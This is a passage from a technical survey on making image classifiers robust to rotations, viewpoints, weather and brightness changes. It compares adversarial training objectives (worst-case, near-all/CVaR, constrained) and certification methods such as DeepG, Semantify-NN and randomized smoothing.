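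Searching with an exact gradient takes the fewest steps, and the number of steps need not grow with the number of parameters, but it requires a differentiable renderer. Alcorn and colleagues found that theirs produced poorer pictures than an ordinary graphics engine and was several orders of magnitude slower. They could also estimate gradients with the faster engine by changing each parameter slightly in both directions. This takes two renders per parameter at every step, so it is slow for a detailed car shape, which has many parameters, but not for a camera, which has few.

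The steering search needs little compute because it leaves out combinations of degradations. The compute it needs grows in proportion to the number of degradations, and each round of training uses nine degraded copies instead of 75. On two ordinary graphics processors, the network was more accurate after 2,500 seconds than competing networks were after 25,000.

VIAT requires the most computation. Its search method, GMVFool, needs about three minutes per object on one processor, compared with eight hours for ViewFool, though part of the saving probably comes from a faster kind of NeRF. For 900 training objects, the initial search would take 45 hours on one processor, while ViewFool's original version would need 300 days. Reusing each distribution of viewpoints over several epochs makes training practical despite the many renders, but the distributions lag behind the network, whose weak viewpoints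 change as it learns.

### From rendered to recorded images

The three experiments provide different amounts of evidence about real cameras. Shen and colleagues used recorded drives but added all the degradations, including snow and fog, by computer. Jain and colleagues worked entirely with pictures from a virtual world. Only Ruan and colleagues trained on rendered objects and tested on photographs.

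VIAT's gains were much smaller on photographs than on rendered views, where accuracy had risen by about 50 points. On Objectron, which has videos of everyday objects from many sides, VIAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.5 points for shoes, 0.9 for chairs, 1.4 for mugs, 3.2 for computers and 5.5 for cameras. On ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects from unusual angles, VIAT raised accuracy from 35.92% to 37.39%, while training on random views gave 36.02%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to VIAT, because nobody chose the photographs to defeat the network and there were fewer viewpoint errors to remove. Still, the small gains leave it unclear how much of the improvement on renders applies to real objects and how much is specific to the look of NeRF images.

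Later work on driving gives more encouraging results when it starts from real photographs. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) uses CARLA, a driving simulator, to replay the same drive in clear and adverse conditions. A network learns the change from these pairs and applies it to real photographs taken in clear conditions. A model that labels every pixel was then trained on the original and altered photographs, with no real photographs of adverse conditions. On real photographs of adverse conditions, it reached a mean intersection over union (the overlap of the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, averaged over classes) of 78.57%, beating the same model trained without the generated images. The method does not search for the worst case, so the result supports training on simulated weather but not min-max training.

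*Sensitivity-Informed Augmentation for Robust Segmentation* (2024) still uses a search. It applies a method much like Shen and colleagues' to pixel labelling, with a related distance in place of the FID, and remeasures the network's sensitivity during training. It reports better results on clean images and real adverse scenes.

*RealWeather* (2026) compares ways of changing the weather in driving videos and finds that methods trained on simulated or synthetic data reproduce common rain and snow but often fail to capture how weather interacts with the scene. Its own videos show more natural drops and wipers on the windscreen, splashes, reflections on wet roads and settled snow. This is the judgement of a competing method's developers, but such gaps do limit the inner search. If a simulator cannot draw reflections on a wet road, no setting of its parameters will reveal that the detector mistakes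 them for cars.

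## What the outer minimisation should minimise

The training methods for snow and viewpoints differ in how they search and in how they combine the losses they find. MRT and MAT add the loss on the original picture to the highest loss they find. MDA sums the losses on random pictures, and VIAT averages the loss over a distribution of bad viewpoints. Each method reduces the losses across Δ to one number per image, and the outer minimisation lowers the average of that number.

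Let q(x) be the label probabilities that the network gives for image x, and let λ be a positive weight. The main choices are:

| Objective | Number to lower for each image |
|---|---|
| Worst loss | max over δ of ℓ(G(x, δ), y; w) |
| Worst and clean loss | max over δ of ℓ(G(x, δ), y; w) + λ ℓ(x, y; w) |
| Clean loss and change penalty | ℓ(x, y; w) + λ max over δ of D(q(G(x, δ)), q(x)) |
| Average loss | mean of ℓ(G(x, δ), y; w) over random δ |
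| Near-all loss | smallest u such that the loss is at most u on all but a share ρ of Δ |

D measures how much the prediction changes. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p log(p/q) over the classes, where p is a class's probability on the altered picture and q its probability on the original. Suppose a network gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10% on the original, and 60% and 40% after a rotation. The divergence is 0.31, even though "cat" is the more likely class both times. The penalty does not depend on the label, so it is zero for a network that gives the same wrong probabilities at every angle, and the classification loss is needed to train the network to predict the right class.

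If the penalty is the worst loss minus the clean loss, the third objective becomes (1 − λ) × clean loss + λ × worst loss. Setting λ = 1 leaves only the worst loss.

### When robustness costs no clean accuracy

Yang and colleagues sort all images into transformation sets. Each set holds one picture in all the positions that occur in the data, such as one house number at every tilt at which people photograph it. Their no-trade-off theorem has four conditions:

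- The sets are disjoint, so every image belongs to exactly one of them.
- Within a set, the label does not depend on the position. A smudged digit may be a 3 for some people and an 8 for others, but the proportions must be the same at every tilt.
- The model class is rich enough to contain every function that is constant on each set.
- Data are unlimited, so training minimises the true expected loss.

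Under these conditions, every classifier with the lowest expected worst loss also has the lowest expected clean loss. The proof can go as follows:

1. Take one set. Because the label does not depend on the position, any given output has the same expected loss at every position. Call the output with the lowest expected loss a⋆.
2. Let f⋆ be the classifier that returns a⋆ throughout the set, and do the same for all other sets. This is possible because the sets are disjoint and the model class is rich enough.
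3. No classifier has a lower clean loss than f⋆, which gives the best output for every image.
4. The output of f⋆ never changes within a set, so its worst loss equals its clean loss. For any classifier, the worst loss is at least as high as the clean loss. No classifier can therefore have a lower worst loss than f⋆ either.
5. Let g be another classifier with the lowest worst loss. Its clean loss is at most its worst loss, which equals the clean loss of f⋆. So g also has the lowest clean loss.

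Yang and colleagues also claim that every classifier with the lowest worst-case loss must be constant on each set. This requires a stricter condition on the loss than they assume. The hinge loss, for example, is zero for every margin above 1, so a classifier with a margin of 2 for an upright digit and 3 for a tilted one is optimal but not constant. The five steps above do not rely on this claim.

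As a converse, they prove that if every position in a set occurs in the data and the loss meets a further condition, ordinary training with unlimited data also leads to a classifier that is constant on each set. This would make min-max training unnecessary, but real data sets are far from this limit. In their experiments on SVHN, a data set of house numbers, an ordinary network classified 95.48% of unaltered pictures correctly but only 18.85% under a grid search over rotations and shifts.

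The theorem does not apply to pixel noise. Every image is the centre of its own ball, and the balls around neighbouring images overlap, so the balls do not divide the images into separate sets.

### Where the conditions fail

Training has to search a fixed range around each picture because nobody knows where the picture lies within its transformation set. Suppose that handwritten sixes lean by up to 50 degrees either way, and that a nine is exactly an upside-down six. Measured from an upright six, the nines lie between 130 and 230 degrees, so the two sets do not overlap. A six that leans 50 degrees to one side has to turn by 100 degrees to reach the other end of its set. The search must therefore allow 100 degrees in both directions, but this also lets it turn the same six the wrong way, to 150 degrees, where it is a nine. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that searching the wider range minimises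 an upper bound on the worst loss over the true sets.

Heavy snow violates the conditions more directly. Suppose two traffic signs are equally common, and 2% of the snow settings bury either sign completely, leaving the same white picture. That picture belongs to both signs' sets, and the label now depends on the amount of snow. We can compare a network that reads every visible sign with certainty and gives each sign 50% on the white picture with one that always gives each sign 50%.

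| Objective | Reads visible signs | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Worst loss | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Worst and clean loss, λ = 1 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Average loss | 0.014 | 0.69 |
| Near-all loss, ρ = 5% | 0 | 0.69 |

Both networks reach the lowest possible worst loss, log 2 or about 0.69, so the worst loss alone cannot distinguish the first network, which can read the sign, from the second. Adding the clean loss, as MRT and MAT do, gives the first network a lower total loss. A change penalty would instead penalise the first network for becoming unsure when the sign disappears, which is the correct response. With a large enough λ, training would make the network less sure of visible signs as well.

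### What the penalty gained on rotated pictures

Yang and colleagues trained a small residual network, ResNet-32, against the rotations and shifts that Engstrom and colleagues had used on CIFAR-10. They tested it on the same 775-point grid and averaged the results over five training runs. In the table, "penalty" means the Kullback–Leibler divergence that they added to the loss on the altered pictures.

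| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, grid | SVHN, clean | SVHN, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.11% | 9.52% | 95.48% | 18.85% |
| Random augmentation | 89.93% | 58.29% | 93.97% | 82.60% |
| Random, with penalty | 89.47% | 73.22% | 96.23% | 90.92% |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.76% | 71.17% | 96.03% | 90.35% |
| Worst-of-10 and clean loss | 93.44% | 68.14% | 96.56% | 88.83% |
| Worst-of-10, with penalty | 90.41% | 77.47% | 96.13% | 92.71% |

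On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to worst-of-10 training reduced the error under grid search from 28.83% to 22.53%, a relative reduction of 22% (the abstract says 20%). On SVHN, the relative reduction was 24%. The penalty required little extra computation.

The penalty also improved accuracy as much as the search did. On CIFAR-10, searching for the worst of ten transformations added 13 points of grid accuracy over random augmentation, and adding the penalty without a search added 15. Random augmentation with a penalty did slightly better than a network whose layers are built to handle quarter turns, shifts and reflections. That network reached 71.64% after training with random rotations.

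Yang and colleagues chose λ by grid accuracy on the test images, which favours the methods with a λ to choose. But a wide range of values beat training without a penalty, so selecting it on the test images probably explains little of the gain. They also repeated some tests on a finer grid of 7,500 points. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points for worst-of-10 training and by 1.3 points for a version with a related penalty, so the coarser grid had not created the penalty's advantage.

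Clean accuracy on SVHN rose from 95.48% with ordinary training to 96.03% with worst-of-10, and to 96.53% with a penalty on the squared difference between outputs. Yang and colleagues connect this gain to their theorem, because house numbers naturally vary in tilt and a turn of 30 degrees does not change the digit. But the theorem implies only that clean accuracy need not fall, so any improvement must come from the limits of real training, perhaps because the altered pictures make up for a finite data set.

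On CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 training lowered clean accuracy by 0.35 points, and adding the penalty lowered it by another 1.35. Most animals and vehicles in photographs are roughly upright, so this training probably emphasises positions that are rare in the clean test set. Combining the worst-case and clean losses gave 93.44% clean accuracy, higher than ordinary training, but lowered grid accuracy by three points. On CIFAR-100, the same combination raised clean accuracy from 70.23% to 73.03%.

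The experiments also show that gradient search can miss most failures and still supply useful training pictures. Five steps of gradient search reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only to 89.87%, while the grid reduced it to 69.74%. Yet when the same five steps were used as the inner search in training without a penalty, the resulting network scored 69.74% on the grid, close to the 71.17% from worst-of-10. With a penalty, they gave the best network of all, at 78.93%. Yang and colleagues do not explain this, but each search starts from a random transformation, so it provides at least the variety of random augmentation.

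### Robustness to nearly all changes

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey, Chamon and colleagues argue that worst-case training gives too much weight to rare events. They choose a probability distribution over the changes in Δ and a small share ρ, and count a classifier as robust at an image if it errs on at most a share ρ of the changes under that distribution. For training, they replace the highest loss with the (1 − ρ) quantile of the loss, or near-all loss.

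Suppose a network classifies one picture at 100 angles, with a loss of 0.1 at 97 of them and a loss of 4 at the other three. The objectives then have these values:

| Objective | Value |
|---|---|
| Average | (97 × 0.1 + 3 × 4) / 100 = 0.217 |
| Worst loss | 4 |
| 95% quantile | 0.1 |
| Average of the worst five | (3 × 4 + 2 × 0.1) / 5 = 2.44 |

At ρ = 5%, the quantile would stay at 0.1 even if the loss at the three bad angles rose to 40. At ρ = 2%, it jumps to 4, the maximum loss. The quantile is hard to lower by gradient steps because it either leaves out the failures or jumps to the maximum.

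Robey and colleagues therefore train on the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the loss over the worst share ρ. In the example this is 2.44. It is never lower than the quantile, so lowering it also lowers a ceiling on the quantile. It can be computed without sorting the losses, as

CVaR = min over t of ( t + E( max(ℓ − t, 0) ) / ρ )

where t is a threshold. For t = 0.1, the three bad angles each exceed the threshold by 3.9, so the average excess is 0.117 and the formula gives 0.1 + 0.117/0.05 = 2.44. Any other t gives at least as much; t = 1, for instance, gives 2.8.

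The training algorithm alternates between the threshold and the weights:

1. Draw random changes for each image and compute their losses.
2. Move the image's threshold t by gradient steps towards the value that minimises the formula.
3. Update the network's weights using only the changes whose loss exceeds t.

The inner problem is now convex in a single scalar unknown for any network, so it has none of the false optima where gradient ascent over angles gets stuck. Solving it also requires no gradients through G.

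Robey and colleagues state that the near-all objective equals the average objective at ρ = 50% if the distribution over Δ is symmetric. The example contradicts this, because its uniform distribution over angles is symmetric but the two objectives differ. The near-all objective at ρ = 50% is the median loss, which is 0.1, while the average is 0.217. CVaR does equal the average when ρ is 100%.

Worst-of-k training lies on the same scale, and k sets its position between the average and the worst case, even where researchers introduced it only as a search that needs little compute. Ten random angles include at least one of the three bad ones with probability 1 − 0.97^10, or 26%, so the expected loss in worst-of-10 training is 0.1 + 0.26 × 3.9, or about 1.12. With a hundred draws it is 3.81.

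### Why the theory favours pixel noise

The main theoretical result in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* concerns two classes of data, each spread around its own centre in d dimensions, and perturbations from a ball of radius ε. For every ρ above zero, the gap between the lowest achievable clean error and the lowest achievable near-all error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, whereas the gap between clean and strict worst-case error does not shrink. The paper also constructs learning problems that need many more training examples for the worst case than for nearly all cases.

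The first result depends on a random point in a high-dimensional ball usually having only a small component in any given direction. Only the part of a perturbation that points towards the other class does harm, and for a random point in a d-dimensional ball of radius ε, this part has a standard deviation of ε/√(d + 2). That is about 2% of ε for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, but 58% of ε for a single parameter such as an angle. Random pixel noise is therefore almost harmless, and finding the harmful direction takes a search, whereas a random rotation often does harm. The theorem gives no reason to expect a gain without a trade-off for rotations or brightness.

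The experiments used only pixel noise, not semantic changes. The noise was drawn uniformly from a ball in the maximum norm. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with noise of up to 8/255. The last column gives the share of test images that the network classifies correctly for at least 99% of noise draws.

| Training | Clean | PGD attack | 99% of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
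| Random noise | 94.21% | 1.08% | 79.19% |
| PGD | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| CVaR | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

CVaR training kept nearly all the clean accuracy and beat the best of nine other methods on the last measure by 5.7 points (the paper reports a lead of more than six). Under attack, it did as badly as ordinary training.

*PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of probabilistic robustness, finds the same trade-off. It reports that adversarial training improves both worst-case and probabilistic robustness but lowers clean accuracy and widens the gap between training and test performance. Methods aimed at probabilistic robustness keep clean accuracy high but give up worst-case robustness.

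Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) tried a compromise in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*. Their inner search adds random noise to each gradient step, so it returns varied harmful images instead of seeking the single worst one. The outer step then weights each loss in proportion to exp(−β × loss), which reduces the influence of extreme cases. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD fell from 45.80% with standard adversarial training to 32.53%, while robustness to random noise at the largest of four scales rose from 77.03% to 80.62%. The 13-point drop in worst-case robustness, which Zhang and colleagues call "nominal", is large for a gain of less than four points. They, too, tested only pixel noise.

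The weights probably don't do what the paper claims. Zhang and colleagues give β = 0.001 as an example, and at that value a loss of 4 has 99.6% of the weight of a loss of zero. A ResNet-18 trained without the weights performed almost the same, scoring 32.15% under PGD and 79.81% under random noise. On a wider network, removing the weights lowered the score under random noise by about three points, which is hard to attribute to such small differences in weight. The noisy search probably caused the drop under attack, since that drop appears with and without the weights.

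### A limit on the loss instead of a weight

All the combined objectives contain a weight λ that someone has to choose, and a good value for one network may be a bad one for another. Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro (2022), in *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning*, set a limit on the loss instead:

minimise over w: E( clean loss ), subject to E( loss on transformed images ) ≤ c

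The program turns the limit into a weight that adjusts itself. It minimises

clean loss + γ × (transformed loss − c)

and after every batch it changes the multiplier γ by a small step times (transformed loss − c), without letting it fall below zero. Take a limit of 0.8 and a step of 0.1. If the transformed loss is 1.1, γ rises by 0.03, and the transformed images count for more in the next update. Once their loss has fallen to 0.6, γ drops by 0.02. If the network meets the limit easily, γ reaches zero and the program trains on clean images alone. For a fixed γ, the method is the same as showing the network the original picture with probability 1/(1 + γ) and a transformed one otherwise.

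One still has to choose the limit c, which Hounie and colleagues did by trying several values and comparing validation accuracy. But a limit is easier to interpret than a weight. A large final γ also means that the limit was hard to meet, and a final γ near zero means that it made no difference by the end of training.

The constraint was meant to involve the worst transformation. Because that is hard to find, the program samples transformations with probability proportional to their loss. In the example with 100 angles, the three bad ones would then come up 55% of the time instead of 3%, and the expected loss would be 2.26. The sampler is a Metropolis–Hastings chain:

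1. Draw a random transformation and compute its loss.
2. Draw another as a proposal. Move to it if its loss is higher, and otherwise with probability (new loss)/(old loss).
3. Repeat step 2 as often as desired and use the last transformation.

This needs no gradient through the transformation. Hounie and colleagues took only two steps. They consider accurate sampling unnecessary because they want only approximate invariance. After two steps in the example, the chain ends at a bad angle just 8.5% of the time, and the expected loss is 0.43. That loss is about the same as for worst-of-three, which also needs three passes through the network, and is much closer to the loss for random augmentation than to the worst case.

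They compared the constrained method with TrivialAugment, which draws its transformations uniformly. With a wide range of common image operations, the constrained method raised test accuracy by 0.4 to 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The largest gain, from 79.86% to 81.19%, was on CIFAR-100 with the smaller of two networks. On SVHN, accuracy fell from 98.11% to 98.01%. At equal limits, sampling in proportion to the loss also gave lower test errors than uniform sampling.

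These accuracies were all measured on unaltered test images, so the experiments show that mildly favouring harder transformations during training can improve ordinary accuracy. They do not measure robustness to the worst transformation or to nearly all transformations.

### Choosing between the worst case and nearly all cases

Under pixel noise, the strongest argument for near-all objectives is that they lose less clean accuracy, since PGD training lost ten points on CIFAR-10. This argument is weaker for rotations and shifts, where worst-of-10 training lost a third of a point on CIFAR-10 and nothing on ImageNet. Near-all objectives also save less computation for these changes, because ten random draws are already a usable search over three parameters.

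Learned weather is a better candidate, because leaving the worst 5% out of the objective can exclude codes that generate snow hiding the sign. MAT had no advantage over random draws in snow, which also suggests that little is lost by giving up the strict worst case. Robey and colleagues mention learned transformation models as a possible extension of CVaR training but do not test them.

An active adversary can choose a δ that causes a failure, however rare that δ is. When δ has few parameters, random search is enough, since a hundred attempts will usually hit a failure region that covers only 1% of Δ. Robustness to 99% of the edits is therefore weak protection for a face recognition system that allows repeated attempts.

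Safety in ordinary use lies somewhere between the two. If failures are independent, a car that misreads signs in 1% of conditions will misread about five of every 500 signs it passes. But failures often occur together. Low sun may be a small share of Δ, yet it affects every sign along the road for an hour. The near-all objective allows a share of failures for each image separately and gives no extra weight to a condition under which all images fail.

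It also needs a distribution over Δ, whereas the worst case needs only the limits. Suppose a network fails when a blur is more than 9 pixels wide, and Δ runs from 0 to 10 pixels. If the width is uniformly distributed, the network fails on 10% of blurs. If the blurred area is uniformly distributed, it fails on 19%. The worst loss is the same either way. We can say that a classifier withstands 99% of the changes it will meet only if we know how often each change occurs on real roads or in real photographs. Sampling uniformly from a convenient range does not provide that information.

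## Proving robustness over a range of brightness or rotation

Testing an image on a grid of angles leaves the angles in between unchecked. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) points out that this is true even of a million evenly spaced angles between 0 and 90 degrees, a spacing of 0.00009 degrees. If a change has finitely many settings, such as shifts by whole pixels, testing every setting can prove robustness. An angle or a brightness shift can take any value in a range, so a proof has to cover whole intervals at once. Such a proof is called a certificate.

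One way to certify robustness is to bound the network's output over an interval of transformation parameters, such as a range of rotation angles. Another is to average the classifier's output over random transformations, so that a limited change to the image can change the average only by a limited amount.

### Why splitting the range helps

Suppose an image has two pixels, (0.5, 0.3), and a classifier's margin is the first pixel minus the second. A brightness shift b between −0.2 and 0.2 changes both pixels equally, so the margin stays at 0.2 and the classifier is correct on this image for every shift in that range.

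Interval bound propagation, the simplest way to calculate limits, records only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. The first pixel lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.1 and 0.5, so the lowest margin it allows is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The proof fails because the method treats the pixels as independent, and so includes an image in which the first pixel is darker and the second brighter, which no brightness shift can produce.

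On a shorter interval of width h, the same calculation gives a lowest margin of 0.2 − h:

| Intervals | Width of each | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When the range is split into four intervals, the limit is positive on each, which proves robustness over the whole range. Splitting works because pixel values can't move as far in opposite directions on a short interval, but each interval needs its own calculation.

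### Turning the transformation into layers

Semantify-NN, the method of Mohapatra and colleagues, accounts for how the pixels change together. It adds layers in front of the network that compute the altered image from the parameters of the change, such as the rotation angle. These layers take the parameters as input and hold the original pixel values as constants. A verifier built for norm balls can then work with one or two parameters instead of thousands of pixels.

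The extra layers use the same rectified linear units as the network. With ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), clipping a level z to the range from 0 to 1 is

clip(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1)

For z = 1.3, this gives 1.3 − 0.3 = 1. The verifier bounds each quantity with linear functions of the parameter instead of constants. In the two-pixel example, (0.5 + b) − (0.3 + b) is exactly 0.2, without any splitting.

Mohapatra and colleagues compared the range of hue shifts they could prove harmless with the smallest harmful shift that a grid search found. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, setting separate limits for every pixel proved robustness to shifts of up to 2.8 degrees on the colour wheel. The extra layers raised this to 24 degrees, and splitting the range raised it to 108. The grid search found failures at 118 degrees, so the proven range could grow by at most 10 degrees. These figures are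 averages over 200 images, and the tests checked only whether each image could be misclassified as one randomly chosen wrong class.

Rotation is harder because one pixel influences another only within a narrow range of angles, where its influence rises and falls sharply. Without splitting the range of angles, the method proved robustness to 0.008 degrees for the same network. Good results would have required about 40,000 intervals. Mohapatra and colleagues therefore used intervals of half a degree and divided each into 100 parts. For every neuron, the program calculates a range on each part, merges the 100 ranges and builds one set of linear limits from the result. This proved robustness to 10.7 degrees, while grid search found failures at 30.8, so the classifier's robustness between those two angles is unknown.

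A wide range would need to be split into smaller ones even for a perfect classifier. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that a single set of linear bounds that certifies some images also certifies every weighted average of them. The average of a handwritten 1 leaning far left and the same 1 leaning far right is a faint X. A proof that covers both in one step would have to show that the network classifies the X as a 1.

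### Lines above and below each pixel

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, which bounds the final value of each rotated pixel directly. It looks for one straight line below the pixel's value and one above it, as functions of the angle φ. Bounding every sine, product and interpolation step separately would add some slack each time.

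Balunović and colleagues illustrate the method with one pixel of a handwritten digit and angles from 0 to π/4 radians (45 degrees). The program finds the lower line as follows:

1. Compute the pixel at a few angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, its values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The closest line that stays below or on all five points is 1.07 − 0.90φ.
2. Limit the error between the samples. At φ = 0 the line is at 1.07, which is higher than any pixel value can be, so it is not yet a valid lower limit. The program calculates the steepest possible slope L of the difference between line and pixel. In a piece of width h, the difference can exceed its value at the centre by at most Lh/2. The program keeps cutting the piece with the highest limit, and here it finds that the line is too high by at most 0.10.
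3. Lower the line by that amount, to 0.97 − 0.90φ. This is a valid limit at every angle in the interval.

A constant lower limit could be no higher than 0.44, the value at 0.7 radians. The line is much tighter for small angles. A separate verifier propagates the lines for all pixels through the network and checks whether the correct class always has the highest score.

For GeoRobust, Wang and colleagues only estimate a steepest slope, whereas DeepG calculates one that the pixel provably cannot exceed.

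*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) introduces Super-DeepG, a much faster version of DeepG. It replaces DeepG's repeated steps with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. On 100 MNIST images with rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, Super-DeepG took 0.40 seconds per image, compared with 211 seconds for DeepG. Part of this 526-fold speed-up comes from the hardware, because DeepG ran without a graphics processor.

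The speed makes smaller intervals practical. With intervals of 6 degrees, both versions certified 86 of the 100 images. With intervals of 1 degree, they certified 98, every image that the network classified correctly without rotation. The robust accuracy on this sample is therefore exactly 98%.

### Training on an upper bound

Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, used such limits for training. Their method, certified geometric training, replaces the inner search with interval bound propagation. For an interval of angles, the program takes the lowest possible score of the correct class and the highest possible score of every other class. It then computes the loss as if all these scores occurred together. For any interval,

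loss found by search ≤ worst loss ≤ loss from the limits

Training on the right-hand side covers every angle in the interval, including bad ones that a search could miss, but it also penalises failures that cannot happen. In the two-pixel example, the margin is always 0.2, so the logistic loss is 0.60. The limits for the undivided range allow a margin of −0.2 and a loss of 0.80, so training would change the weights to prevent an error that no brightness shift can cause.

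Covering the full range at every update would take too long. For each update, Yang and colleagues draw a random angle θ and a short interval around it, and minimise

κ × ℓ(G(x, θ), y; w) + (1 − κ) × (loss from the limits on θ − ν to θ + ν)

where κ sets the weight of ordinary accuracy and ν is half the width of the interval. The second term is an upper bound on the worst loss in that interval only. Over many updates, training lowers the average of these bounds, and an average can hide a bad interval. If the bound is 0.1 on nine intervals and 2 on a tenth, the average is 0.29, while the worst loss may be as high as 2. The guarantee comes from checking every interval after training.

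The calculation has to be fast enough to run at every update. The angle and the image size alone determine which original pixels contribute to a rotated pixel, and by how much, so the program works this out once and reuses it for all images.

The table compares networks trained this way with DeepG's networks, which had PGD training on pixel noise combined with random augmentation.

| Training and verifier | Data and range | Images | Clean | Certified | Seconds per image |
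|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, DeepG, 6° intervals | MNIST, ±30° | 100 | 98.0% | 86.0% | 48 |
| PGD, Super-DeepG, 1° intervals | MNIST, ±30° | 100 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 0.40 |
| Certified training | MNIST, ±30° | 10,000 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 0.00045 |
| PGD, Super-DeepG, 1° intervals | CIFAR-10, ±10° | 100 | 74.0% | 65.0% | 1.9 |
| Certified training | CIFAR-10, ±10° | 10,000 | 80.5% | 63.2% | 0.47 |

Yang and colleagues concluded that training a network to be certifiable is more effective than using a more precise verifier. Later results weaken this conclusion, because Super-DeepG reached 98% on MNIST without retraining the network. On CIFAR-10, both approaches reach 65% on DeepG's 100 images. Certified training still has the advantage in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and in speed, but its fast verifier works poorly on other networks. On the PGD network for CIFAR-10, it never certified more than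 23% of images, however finely Cohen and colleagues split the range.

Certification remains difficult on larger images. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, certified training for rotations of up to 5 degrees gave a wide residual network 32.2% clean accuracy and 17.4% certified accuracy. Super-DeepG certified 18 of 100 images for a network without geometric training.

Yang and colleagues also trained networks to steer a car from camera images rotated by up to 2 degrees. With ordinary training and random rotations, the average error on unrotated images was 6.07 degrees, but the calculated limits on the steering angle were 180 degrees apart. With certified training, the average error was 5.36 degrees and the limits were only 5.43 degrees apart. The 180-degree range means that the calculation could not rule out any steering angle, not that a slight rotation would really make the first network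 steer in any direction.

### Brightness and random shifts

Randomized smoothing, which averages over random changes, does not require any calculation inside the network. It usually adds random noise to every pixel, but *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) randomizes the nuisance parameter instead. For brightness, the smoothed classifier draws a random shift from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, adds it to the whole image, and records the class probabilities. It repeats this many times and returns the class with the highest average probability.

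If an adversary first brightens the image by a, the random shifts are centred on a instead of 0, because two shifts in a row equal one shift by their sum, a property called additivity. When a is small compared with σ, the old and new distributions overlap heavily, so the average probabilities cannot change much.

Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If a class has average probability p before the shift, it has at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − a/σ) afterwards and at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + a/σ). Let p₁ be the probability of the top class and p₂ that of the runner-up. The prediction cannot change as long as the shift is smaller than

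(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Suppose σ = 0.3, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the certified shift is 0.15 × 4.65, or about 0.70. After a shift of 0.4, the top class still has a probability of at least 84% and the runner-up at most 16%.

The program has to estimate these probabilities. Li and colleagues used 100,000 random shifts per image and replaced each estimate with a cautious limit that has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Even if all 100,000 shifts give the same class, this proves only that p₁ is at least 99.993%, which caps the certified shift in the example at about 1.14. The 0.1% is the chance that a certificate is false, whereas ρ in near-all training is the share of changes on which the classifier may fail.

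When contrast also varies, the parameters of successive changes no longer simply add. Li and colleagues write the altered image as eᵏ(x + b), with contrast parameter k and brightness shift b. If the adversary changes the contrast by k and the smoothed classifier then applies a random brightness shift b′, the result is eᵏ(x + e⁻ᵏb′). Higher contrast therefore makes the random shifts smaller relative to the image. They calculate how much this can change the class probabilities and correct the certificate for it.

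### What clipping does to the argument

A certified brightness shift of 0.70 would cover most of the scale from 0 to 1, but the proof assumes that pixel values can go outside that range. For example, brightening two pixels with values 0.8 and 0.9 by 0.4 and then darkening them by 0.4 should restore their original values. If saving the image clips both values to 1 after the brightening, both pixels end at 0.6 instead. Clipped shifts are therefore not additive, so the certificate does not cover clipped images.

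Li and colleagues do not model clipping in their brightness and contrast changes, so for a real image file, their brightness certificate holds only until the first pixel reaches 0 or 1. If an image's pixel values range from 0.10 to 0.85, the proof covers darkening by at most 0.10 and brightening by at most 0.15, even if the certified shift is larger. If an image already contains both pure black and pure white, the certificate covers no brightness change.

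Clipping causes no such problem for limits calculated through the network, because Semantify-NN represents clipping as two rectified linear units. Smoothing could also account for clipping with the method Li and colleagues use for rotation, since clipped levels still change continuously with the shift, but this would take much more computation.

### Covering the curve of rotated images

Rotating an image by 15 degrees twice does not give quite the same image as rotating it by 30 degrees once, because each rotation interpolates between pixels. Averaging over random angles therefore does not give the same guarantee as averaging over random brightness shifts. Li and colleagues return to pixel noise and cover the curve of rotated images with a chain of overlapping balls:

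1. Rotate the image to N evenly spaced angles.
2. At each angle, estimate the class probabilities under normally distributed pixel noise. The formula for brightness now gives a Euclidean distance within which the smoothed classifier keeps its label. Let R be the smallest of these distances.
3. Calculate an upper limit M on the distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest of the N samples.
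4. If the label is correct at every sampled angle and M is smaller than R, the balls cover the whole curve and the image is certified.

M is the error bound that covers the angles between the samples. The program calculates it without using the classifier, by measuring distances at many further angles and adding an allowance based on the fastest the distance could change between them. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 556 angles for the classifier and a grid of 200 points between neighbouring angles for the distances, which took under two seconds per image.

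The slope is bounded only if no pixel changes suddenly. Filling the empty corners after a rotation can cause sudden changes, so Li and colleagues blacken everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, which is about 21% of a square image.

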